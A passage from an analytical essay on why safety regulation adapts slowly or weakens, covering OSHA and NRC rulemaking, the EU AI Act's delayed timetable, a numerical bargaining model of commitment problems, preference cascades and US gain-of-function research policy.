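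Industrial chemicals are an example. A 1970 law required OSHA to adopt existing industry and federal standards within two years, without the usual consultation. By 2012, the vast majority of the industry standards it adopted had not changed, despite decades of new technology. In 1989, OSHA tried to set or update its limits for more than 400 airborne chemicals at once. An appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because the agency had not shown a significant risk for each substance. Manufacturers could still use chemicals that the old limits did not cover. In the 2000s, investigators linked severe and irreversible lung disease among workers in microwave-popcorn factories to diacetyl, a flavouring for which OSHA had no standard.

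Faster updates help only if regulators know what to change. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people cannot foresee the effects of a technology while it is young and easy to alter. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that altering it is slow and expensive. This problem is called the *Collingridge dilemma*. He recommended choosing flexible technologies, making decisions that are easy to reverse, and learning from small trials. This advice is sensible for most products but much less useful when a single failed trial could start an epidemic.

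The *pacing problem* is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes contrasted exponential change in technology with incremental change in law. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, give the example of a cluster of deaths in New York in the late nineteenth century, when alternating-current power lines spread without regulation. They trace the problem to several causes besides the difficulty of foresight. Developers know more about their products than officials do, technology companies can pay higher salaries than governments, and industries lobby to keep arrangements that benefit them. Streamlined procedures would do little about most of these causes.

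### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has met several of these obstacles. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 without separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie today's chatbots. Legislators added those rules during negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), and its duties apply in stages. Duties for providers of new general-purpose models began in August 2025. Those for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or marks school exams, were due to follow on 2 August 2026.

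In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules (Euronews, 2025). The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, and according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies access to those standards before they had to comply. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own safety rules (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

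Tech Jacks Solutions noted that the May 2026 agreement kept 2 August 2026 as the date when the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, would begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the ban's starting date.

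If the new dates hold, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, a little less than OSHA's average. Postponing them took about eight months. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had to agree to both the law and the postponement, so the number of veto players cannot explain the difference in speed. Moving a date is much simpler than writing a law, and the approaching deadline made the decision hard to put off.

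### The case for slowness

Slow change has advantages. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make a company comply with a rule that may soon disappear, and note that frequent reversals can make an agency look weak or open to political pressure. Veto players also stop a temporary majority from dismantling a control that took decades to build. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* argues that politicians who expect to keep bargaining with one another can agree to be both steady and flexible. It therefore disputes the usual view that countries with many veto players must struggle to adapt their policies, while countries with few adapt them more easily.

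Slowness can also prevent errors. Courts or Congress completely invalidated two of the 58 standards in GAO's sample. One was the 1989 update of the chemical limits, which took 15 months and was the fastest in the sample. The other was the ergonomics standard, which OSHA had rushed through its final stages. Two cases are weak evidence, and other quick standards survived, but OSHA lost years of work in both cases.

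Slow rulemaking can also lead to deaths. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, federal accident investigators had recommended a rule on explosive dust after several fatal accidents. Two years later, while OSHA was still working through its procedures, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly against legislating early. He says new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws tend to protect established companies and lock in early designs. Legislators cannot gather the detailed knowledge needed to regulate a technology that is still changing, and large companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Rulemaking has also become so laborious that agencies avoid updating their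 rules. Dickinson would therefore leave most regulation to general law on injuries, contracts, fraud and crime, which judges can apply to new cases. He accepts that new technology sometimes justifies changing the law, but wants such changes to be rare, modest and general.

This approach works best when harms are small enough to compensate and common enough to produce court cases, and an engineered epidemic would be neither. A general rule requires American employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. OSHA used it against Walmart after a crowd of shoppers killed a worker in 2008, although the agency had no standard on crowds. But OSHA has to prove that the industry recognises the hazard, which officials told GAO may not be possible when a hazard is just emerging. Dickinson's point about outdated rules also supports a different remedy, arranging in advance for rules to be revised.

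### Reviews, triggers and delegated standards

The simplest way to speed up a regulator is to give it a deadline. Congress or the courts set timetables for nine of OSHA's 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average, about half as long as the rest. In the model, that speedup would raise *a* from about 0.12 to 0.22. Deadlines may not explain the whole difference, since Congress exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures and probably chose hazards it already agreed on.

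Orders to review old rules have a poor record. American presidents from Jimmy Carter to Bill Clinton issued them, but McCray and colleagues found a public account of the results for only one, a 90-day review in 1992. An economist who had advised on that review later wrote that it was difficult to identify specific changes it had produced.

McCray and colleagues examined 32 federal initiatives for revising rules, looking for *planned adaptation*, in which a government commits in advance to re-examine a policy from scratch and gathers new evidence to inform the review. Only five qualified, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some programmes collected evidence that nobody used. For example, the federal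 road safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the studies had led to a revision.

The air pollution programme shows that reviews required by law can lead a regulator to update its standards, even when it misses deadlines. Since 1980, EPA has had to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. It often missed the date, and several reviews began only after lawsuits, but it completed reviews for all six and changed many of the standards, relaxing some and tightening others. It revised the standard for airborne particles three times in about 30 years. Each revision followed the scientific evidence, and the focus moved from visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometres and then to those under 2.5, as studies found that smaller particles did more harm. Congress had also funded a ten-year research programme to produce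 evidence for the reviews.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. This makes it harder for officials to shape the findings around a decision they have already made. The pressure for planned adaptation came mostly from outside the agencies, so a regulator may never adopt it without outside pressure. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that considered planned adaptation for synthetic biology, autonomous cars and precision medicine.

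Regulators can revise rules in response to events rather than on a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every American civil aviation accident, and Congress made it independent in 1975 after a dispute over cargo doors that had failed in flight. It has issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80 percent of them. Aviation has enough accidents and near misses to learn from. Waiting for a nuclear explosion or an engineered epidemic would be far too late, so regulators of those dangers have to learn from smaller events, such as the spills and needlesticks that laboratories report.

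A trigger can also be a numerical threshold. Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, the developer of a general-purpose model normally takes on extra duties once the model's training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can revise that threshold without a new law. It may need to, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and an unrevised threshold would become outdated like any other fixed rule.

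Delegating the details to technical bodies saves legislators time, but it can cause delays later. The AI Act's high-risk rules had to wait for technical standards to be written, and OSHA quickly adopted industry standards in the 1970s but then left them unchanged for decades. EPA has a better arrangement for toxic air pollutants. Congress listed 187 of them by name and told the agency to base its limits on available technology, so EPA does not have to prove again that each one is dangerous. It must review the limits at least every eight years.

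### The risks of fast powers

Emergency powers are faster than any of these designs. If workers face grave danger, OSHA can issue a temporary standard that takes effect on publication, without prior consultation. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and federal courts suspended or struck down at least part of five, including the 1983 standard on asbestos. OSHA had estimated that six months of tighter asbestos limits would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the projection too uncertain and thought that this kind of analysis deserved public scrutiny.

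Such scrutiny protects against abuse as well as error, because officials can use a power to act quickly to loosen a control as easily as to tighten it. The 1992 review came with a freeze on new federal regulations and instructions for agencies to remove "unnecessary and burdensome" ones. McCray and colleagues excluded a few programmes from their final list because agencies had changed or abolished rules without a concerted attempt to find out what the rules were achieving. Agencies can also avoid formal rulemaking by relying on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which Dickinson criticises as less transparent and accountable.

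Safeguards can make an emergency power unusable, however. OSHA has to replace an emergency standard with a permanent one within six months, and the permanent one needs the same evidence that normally takes years to collect. As of 2012, OSHA had not issued an emergency standard in almost three decades. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which has a similar power, had issued five since 1987 without a legal challenge. It regulates only one industry, courts review its rules under a more lenient standard, and its inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year.

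## Sudden shifts in power

A safety rule lasts as long as the people able to break it prefer to keep it, and a shift in power changes who is able to break it. A general, a party or a company that always disliked the rule may become strong enough to abolish or ignore it. This can happen even though nobody has changed their mind about the rule and the hazard is the same as before. Faster procedures for updating the rule would not help if the people who now control those procedures do not want it.

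### How an institution changes its own support

The laboratory technician who jabbed her finger reports it as long as the cost of reporting, *c*, is below the expected cost of silence, *h* + *pF*. That comparison treats all four quantities as fixed, but Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, point out that the institution itself slowly changes some of them. They call conditions *quasi-parameters* if people take them as given when deciding what to do, but the institution changes them over the years. An institution is self-reinforcing if its side effects widen the range of circumstances in which people comply with it, and self-undermining if they narrow that range.

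One case is medieval Genoa, where rival clans brought in an outsider, the *podestà*, to govern with soldiers of his own. No clan could seize the city, because he could side with the others against it. This kept the peace for a long time, but each clan still had reason to arm itself and recruit followers, and the arrangement eventually broke down. In Venice, the rules for filling offices made a clan's strength less useful, and the clans mattered less over time.

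Safety regulation could lose or gain political support over time. If reporting works so well that accidents become rare, legislators may decide they are paying for too many inspectors, and cuts would give technicians less reason to report. But years of inspection create safety officers whose careers depend on the system, and companies that have paid for safe equipment and don't want careless rivals to undercut them. Both groups slow updates to the rules, but they also defend the rules against repeal.

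A self-undermining institution can look healthy until a small shock hits it. Suppose the technician loses 5 if she reports a problem and, at first, 10 if she stays silent. Over a decade, cuts to inspection reduce the loss from silence to 6, but she keeps reporting. A political campaign that raises the loss from reporting to 7 would not have changed her decision at the start of the decade, but now it leads her to stay silent.

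### Why a rising power cannot make a believable promise

The prospect of a shift in power can be enough to destroy an agreement. In a *commitment problem*, a bargain fails because a side that is gaining power cannot bind itself to honour the terms later. James Fearon set out the idea in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, about why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a rising state that would like to guarantee its future good behaviour to a declining one. Both would prefer the guarantee to a war, but they know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

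Robert Powell developed a general condition for this kind of failure in 2004. Bargains fail when the shift in power in one period is larger than the benefit of peace. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argued that the same mechanism is at work in preventive wars, in attacks by a side that would gain from striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

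A small example shows how. Two sides divide a stake worth 1 in each of two periods. The stake could be territory, or the right to decide how strictly to control a technology. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes what is left in both periods, and fighting destroys a tenth of the stake. The declining side would now win with probability 0.7, so fighting at once gives it an average of

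0.7 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.26.

If it waits, its chance of winning falls by *d*. The rising side can offer it at most the whole stake in the first period. In the second period, the rising side will offer no more than the declining side could then get by fighting, which is 0.9(0.7 − *d*). Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9(0.7 − *d*) = 1.63 − 0.9*d*,

and this is less than 1.26 when *d* exceeds about 0.41.

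These numbers illustrate Powell's comparison. By waiting, the declining side loses 0.9*d* in fighting strength. In return, it can gain at most 0.37 in the first period, by getting the whole stake of 1 instead of the 0.63 it could expect from fighting over that period alone. The bargain fails when the loss is greater than this maximum gain.

Both sides lose when that happens. Suppose *d* is 0.5. Both sides would do better with a deal that gave the declining side 1 now and 0.3 later than they would by fighting. The rising side would get 0.7 from the deal, compared with an expected 0.54 from a fight. But by the second period the declining side could get only 0.18 by fighting, so the rising side would have no reason to give it 0.3. The declining side foresees this, expects 1.18 in total from peace, and fights.

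The threshold of 0.41 applies if the rising side keeps all the savings from peace in the second period. If the declining side could count on receiving those savings, the threshold would be about 0.52, so better bargaining can raise the threshold but not eliminate it.

### Why the speed of the shift matters

With a third period, a loss of power that would start a fight if it came all at once can pass peacefully if it is gradual. Fighting immediately is now worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.89 to the declining side. If its chance of winning drops from 0.7 to 0.3 after the first period, it can expect only 0.9 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.54 from the other two. Even with the whole first-period stake, peace gives it 1.54, so it fights. If its chance instead drops to 0.5 after the first period and to 0.3 after the second, it can expect 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.90 from the last two. Peace is then worth up to 1.90, slightly more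 than fighting.

The total loss is the same in both versions. The rising side can compensate the declining side only from the current period's stake, which is enough if the loss is spread over several periods but not if it happens all at once. A longer future also makes the bargain harder to sustain, because the winner of an early fight keeps its prize for longer. With two periods, the declining side could accept a single drop of 0.41, but with three it could accept only about 0.21. Agreements should therefore be especially hard to sustain when the winner expects a permanent advantage, as a government or company might if it gained power through advanced AI.

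The model assumes that one fight settles every later period. If the loser could recover and demand a new division, fighting early would secure much less. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) argues that the usual account is incomplete because it does not explain how a costly fight solves the commitment problem.

Shifts as large as those in the example are also unusual. If a side starts with a 70 percent chance of winning, that chance would have to fall below 30 percent before the next round of bargaining to pass the two-period threshold. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. A new weapon, however, can change the military balance much faster than economic growth does.

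### Arms control and newly powerful industries

The weapons that each side gives up in an arms treaty are also a source of its bargaining power. A state that dismantles its missiles first becomes the declining side by keeping its word. Negotiators can reduce this danger by dividing the cuts into small steps that both sides take together, which lets inspectors confirm that neither side is pulling ahead. The START treaty of 1991, for example, spread cuts in American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces over three phases and seven years, which also gave both sides time to dismantle the weapons.

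Inspection does not solve the problem if the shift in power comes from something the treaty does not cover. A state that expects its rival to perfect a new kind of weapon has reason to build up its own forces first, even if the rival complies fully with the treaty. Rival claimants to a collapsing state's nuclear weapons face the same problem, usually without a treaty or inspectors.

A legislature can have a similar problem with a fast-growing industry. Companies ask for light rules while their technology is young and offer to accept strict ones once the dangers are clear. By then the companies may employ many voters, pay for election campaigns and supply services the government needs, which gives them enough power to go back on the offer. This makes the Collingridge dilemma worse, because waiting for evidence also means waiting until the industry is harder to control. Legislators who foresee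 this may impose strict rules early, on poor evidence, and lose useful products.

The industry could make its offer believable by giving up something in advance. For instance, it might accept a law under which its licences expire unless the regulator renews them. A deadlock would then stop the companies from operating instead of leaving them free of new rules.

An industry's growing power can also prompt a government to create a regulator. Justice Sonia Sotomayor describes an example in her dissent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a president's right to dismiss regulators. Congress responded to the growing strength of the railroads in 1887 by setting up the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose five members the president could remove only for specified failings.

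The analogy between regulation and war is weak in several respects. Courts can hold a company to the conditions of its licence, at least until the company persuades legislators to change the law, whereas no court can reliably hold a powerful state to its promises. The next government can repeal strict early rules, so they don't settle the matter as a decisive victory would. Companies can also benefit from the rules that restrain them, because an accident at one reactor may turn the public against every other reactor. A regulator also has little power of its own. It depends on the legislature, the courts and the executive, and any of these can weaken or redirect it without the industry having to defeat it.

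### Removing a nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. It has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, so one seat normally comes open each year. No more than three commissioners can belong to the same party, and the law allows the president to remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Under these rules, a new president could choose a new chair immediately but would need about three years to fill a majority of the seats if nobody left early. The rules spread a change of control over several steps, like the two smaller drops in the three-period example.

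On 13 June 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Los Angeles Times, *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety*, 2025). Hanson's term was due to run until 2029, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025). No president had fired one of the agency's commissioners since it began in 1975 (Washington Examiner, *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

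Hanson said Trump had given no cause for firing him. A White House spokeswoman quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". The NRC said it had operated with fewer than five commissioners before and would do so again. The vacancy was later filled, and all five commissioners appeared before a House subcommittee to discuss the agency's 2027 budget, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing*.

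A year after the dismissal, the Supreme Court removed most of the legal basis for challenging similar dismissals. *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The Court held that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will because the commission exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from dismissal.

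The ruling did not directly address the NRC, but the majority treated writing and enforcing binding rules for private companies as executive work, and the NRC does both. Sotomayor listed the NRC among the commissions likely to lose their independence. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) similarly concluded that members of dozens of commissions probably now serve at the president's pleasure. The main exception is the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a separate case on the same day. The clause protecting NRC commissioners is still in the law, but a commissioner who relied on it in court today would probably lose.

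### The case for presidential control

Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that voters need to know whom to blame when officials use power badly. They can vote out a president, but not a commissioner with a fixed term. He also disputed the idea that independent agencies are apolitical, since an agency that does not answer to the president tends to come under Congress's influence instead. These points are reasonable for nuclear safety too, because a president who controls the regulator would find it harder to disown its decisions after an accident.

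Sotomayor replied that presidents already had considerable influence over such commissions, because they usually choose the chair and can use the budget process to affect policy. They could also remove a commissioner who performed badly. The ruling lets them remove one who performs well but disagrees with them. It also lets them get around the limit on members from one party by dismissing everyone from the other. At the NRC, a change of control that would have taken about three years can now happen in a day.

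Congress gave these commissions broad powers partly because the president would not fully control them, which the Congressional Research Service calls the "fundamental bargain" of independent agencies. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, warned in a separate opinion that it creates a "ratchet effect". Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority, but a president is likely to veto any attempt to take it back, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. As in the commitment problem, the side that gained power has little reason to return what it received under the old terms.

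Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners to be present before a commission acts, or more than a bare majority of votes so that at least one member of the minority party has to agree. The Congressional Research Service notes that such requirements could make it harder for an agency to act quickly, or at all. A hazard that needs an urgent response would then be more dangerous.

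### Faster licensing and new standards

Three weeks before he dismissed Hanson, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, in which he criticised the NRC for approving so few reactors in recent decades. The order required the agency to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to reconsider its radiation standards. The NRC also had 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations.

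The push for faster licensing began before the order and came from both parties. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to update its mission statement and gave it new powers to hire and reward staff. The mission in the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) is still to protect public health and safety, but now "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

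There are good arguments for some of these changes. A reviewer who spends months on a minor question has less time for a serious one, and slow approval of a safer design can keep older plants running for longer. According to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026), the agency has since October 2025 handled many changes to existing licences with a method that concentrates staff time on the issues that matter most for safety. In March 2026 it published optional licensing rules for advanced reactors of many designs. The administration also wants new reactors to supply electricity for AI, Behr reported in *White House fires NRC commissioner* (2025).

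Other changes reduce existing protections more directly. In July 2026 the NRC proposed fixed thresholds to replace its requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which means that plants must reduce exposure below the legal limit where they reasonably can. The proposal would also let some workers' doses be averaged over several years and let operators request higher public dose limits in certain circumstances. Supporters can argue that fixed thresholds are clearer and that reducing very small doses wastes money. The merits of the change depend largely on how harmful low doses are, which is difficult to measure.

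In September, the NRC proposed further changes to its rules for licensing and overseeing reactors (Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*). On 12 November 2026, it announced a narrower role for its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that Congress established to advise on reactor hazards. The committee will concentrate on new designs and other questions important to safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The NRC used a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal stage unless it attracts significant objections.

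Altogether, the order has led to 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations and to revisions of 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). OSHA took almost eight years on average to finish a standard, so a president's control can make a regulator rewrite its rules faster. But the adaptation rate may not have risen, because a fast revision in the wrong direction increases the lag.

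### Known effects and feared ones

GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 people between July 2024 and June 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, put the workforce at roughly 2,800 full-time equivalents at the start of 2025, so the loss is more than a sixth. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the agency hired only 17 people and lost 289.

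It is less clear how much of this the political changes caused. Most of the people who left retired voluntarily, and the period GAO studied begins ten months before the executive order. The NRC has long had trouble keeping staff, and the nuclear industry competes for the same engineers. The agency also made little use of the help Congress offered in the ADVANCE Act. By July 2026 it had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people, but had not used its new powers to hire directly or offer more flexible pay.

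The NRC also failed to complete some of its planned reactor inspections for 2025. It attributes this to that autumn's lapse in federal funding, which also delayed inspection reports on pathogen laboratories. Another weakness predates most of these events. In May 2025, GAO listed nine priority recommendations for the agency, on matters including the security of radioactive materials, and GAO (2026) reported a year later that the NRC had carried out none of them.

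Critics fear that commissioners will approve unsafe designs to keep their jobs, that weaker standards will expose workers to more radiation, and that a smaller staff will miss warning signs. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Fires Nuclear Regulatory Commissioner, Undermining Public Safety* (2025), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, said that Hanson's dismissal undermined the agency's independence and integrity. In their letter to Nieh, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray raise similar concerns while supporting efficient regulation. They do not cite an accident or a higher radiation dose caused by the changes. They ask what data the NRC will use to detect such effects, whether it has postponed inspections to make time for rewriting rules, and what would lead it to restore a requirement it had removed. A clear answer to the last question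 would bring the overhaul closer to planned adaptation.

Removing commissioners at will could also slow the nuclear expansion that the administration wants. The American Nuclear Society (2025), which represents nuclear professionals, warned that arbitrary dismissals create uncertainty that could delay new reactors. A company that expects to run a reactor for decades needs rules that will outlast the current president, but the next president could also replace commissioners and change the rules. Frequent changes would be costly for the company even if each set of rules were adequate.

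The effect on safety will take longer to judge. The agency's head says small reactors could be running by 2030 (Washington Examiner's *Small nuclear reactors could be operational by 2030, chief regulator says*), so reactors licensed under the new rules will have little operating record before then. Even a few years without an accident would prove little. Inspection findings, workers' radiation doses and written objections from the NRC's own staff could reveal a problem much earlier, if the agency keeps collecting and publishing them.

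## Sudden shifts in values and priorities

A regulator can weaken when the people who direct it, obey it or work for it come to want something different, even if nobody has gained power over it. This can change the regulator's goal, the public's willingness to cooperate with it, or the professional norms that lead staff to report problems.

### From a change of values to weaker control

A new goal affects safety by changing a regulator's budgets and schedules. If voters come to care more about cheap energy or beating a foreign rival, their leaders may tell the regulator to work faster, judge its managers by the number of approvals, and move staff from inspection to licensing. Inspectors then visit less often and find fewer faults. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's revised mission, which now mentions enabling the use of nuclear technology, could have this effect. But if voters come to fear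 the technology itself, a new goal can tighten control.

Agencies depend on public cooperation because they cannot force everyone to obey. Suppose an agency oversees 10,000 people and can pursue 200 violations a year. If 1 percent of them break a rule, it can pursue all 100 cases. If 5 percent do, it can pursue only 200 of the 500, so an offender's chance of a penalty drops to 40 percent and breaking the rule becomes more tempting for everyone else.

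Reporting norms can change without any visible disobedience. The technician with the contaminated needle weighed the cost of reporting, *c*, against the expected cost of silence, *h* + *pF*. She may also think that hiding an accident is wrong, or fear what her colleagues would think. If *g* stands for that loss, she reports as long as

*c* < *h* + *pF* + *g*.

Let *c* be 5, the health risk *h* be 1, the penalty *F* be 50 and the chance of discovery *p* be 2 percent. The health risk and the expected penalty, *pF*, then add up to 2. She reports if *g* is 4 but not if it falls to 2, perhaps because she has come to see the rule as political theatre. The regulator would then have to more than double *p* to get her to report.

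### Why opinion can change all at once

What people are willing to say in public can change much faster than what they believe. The economist Timur Kuran explained how in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989), and in *Now Out of Never* (1991) he applied the idea to the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe. People often hide unpopular views, which Kuran called *preference falsification*. Hiding their views is uncomfortable, but they could lose friends or a job by speaking out. That risk falls as more people speak out, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be speaking out before he or she will join them.

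Suppose ten scientists privately think a safety rule is pointless, but each has a threshold, the number of others who must criticise the rule before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9. The scientist with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the one with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are criticising the rule.

If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first scientist still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so the criticism stops at one person. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten scientists dislike the rule as much as before, yet an outsider would see one eccentric critic instead of a unanimous revolt. If a reassuring remark from a senior colleague then lowers that threshold back to 1, all ten will speak out.

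The effect depends on whose threshold changes. Raising one person's threshold from 4 to 5 stops the cascade at four people, while raising another's from 9 to 10 silences only the last person. A regulator would learn little from its staff's public statements about which situation it was in.

An experiment reported in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) supports part of this account. Shortly before the 2016 American presidential election, participants were less willing to authorise a donation to an anti-immigrant organisation if others might learn of it. This difference disappeared among those told that Donald Trump was certain to win their state. The news made participants more willing to support the organisation openly, apparently without changing their private preferences.

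As Kuran himself concluded, his model is better at explaining a sudden shift afterwards than at predicting one, because people conceal their thresholds and may not know them. Almost any abrupt change of opinion can fit the model in hindsight, including one in which people really changed their minds.

### Trust in scientists and health agencies

In April 2020, 87 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. By October 2023, 73 percent did, and Republicans accounted for most of the decline. A year later the figure was 76 percent overall, with 88 percent among Democrats and 66 percent among Republicans. Pew published similar results in January 2026, with about nine in ten Democrats and two-thirds of Republicans expressing confidence.

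Trust in particular agencies has been less steady. In a January 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, just under half of adults trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for reliable information about vaccines, down from more than 60 percent in 2023. Slightly over half of Democrats and a little over 40 percent of Republicans trusted it. Democrats' trust had fallen after the Trump administration changed the agency's leadership and its vaccine advice, so trust in a regulator seems to depend partly on who runs it.

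Distrust can reduce compliance with health measures. In 2011, news emerged that the CIA had used a fake vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) found that childhood vaccination rates then fell by 23 to 39 percent in districts with strong support for Islamist parties, relative to districts with less. The vaccines had not changed, so distrust is a convincing explanation. Blair, Morse and Tsai (2017) surveyed residents of Monrovia, Liberia, during the Ebola epidemic. People who distrusted the government took fewer precautions and were less likely to obey its restrictions, although they understood the disease about as well as others did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that better information alone would not have made them cooperate.

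Neither study shows how laboratory staff behave when they distrust a regulator. Public trust probably matters most to pathogen control after an escape, when officials need people to isolate, name their contacts and accept vaccines.

### Fourteen months between pathogen policies

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits. In two studies published in 2012, researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad agreement that work of this kind carries risks of accident and misuse, but much less agreement about its benefits. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments and four disagreed. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research. Some of it raised the possibility that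 Covid-19 had, and that suspicion helped make a dispute among specialists political.

Under a 2017 framework, the federal health department (HHS) gave the riskiest proposals an extra review. As of July 2025, it had listed only four such reviews. Three projects went ahead after changes, and HHS did not fund the fourth. Critics thought agencies were sending too few projects for review.

The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and research institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On 5 May, Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It gave his science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and called for suspending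 federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until that was done. The office also had 90 days to revise the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA and 180 days to produce a strategy for research that receives no federal funding.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, acted quickly. On 7 May it stopped accepting applications for dangerous research and withdrew its instructions for applying the 2024 policy. On 18 June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would end funding for dangerous projects in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest without exceptions. Researchers had 12 days to check their work and report anything NIH had missed.

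In July, NIH suspended about 40 projects. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them and noted that NIH's deputy director had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology led a letter objecting that researchers doing the paused work already faced close scrutiny and that the suspensions would slow the development of treatments.

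Supporters of a ban also objected. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reported that the list included bacterial and fungal projects with little risk to the public but almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent critic of the research, alleged that NIH's virology officers had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting projects they oversaw. If he is right, officials who rejected the new goal withheld the information needed to pursue it. He did not prove the allegation, and the officers may have read the order's definition differently.

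The DNA rules were due on 3 August 2025 and the main policy on 2 September, but neither was published by its deadline. A former NIH adviser told Britschgi that officials had argued over how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

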